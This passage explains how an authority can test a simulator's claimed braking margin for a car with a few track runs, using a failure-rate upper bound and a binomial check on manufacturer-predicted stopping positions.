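Track tests are the most direct check on the simulator, but an authority can run only a few. If a car passes all 25 randomly chosen runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 11%. The authority could learn more from the same number of runs by choosing the scenes itself and asking the manufacturer to predict each stopping position beforehand. If the claimed margin of 0.46 m is right, the real car should overshoot the prediction by more than that in at most 5% of runs. The chance of four or more such overshoots in 25 runs is then at most about 3%, so seeing four would give the authority good reason to reject the margin, even if the car never touched the dummy.
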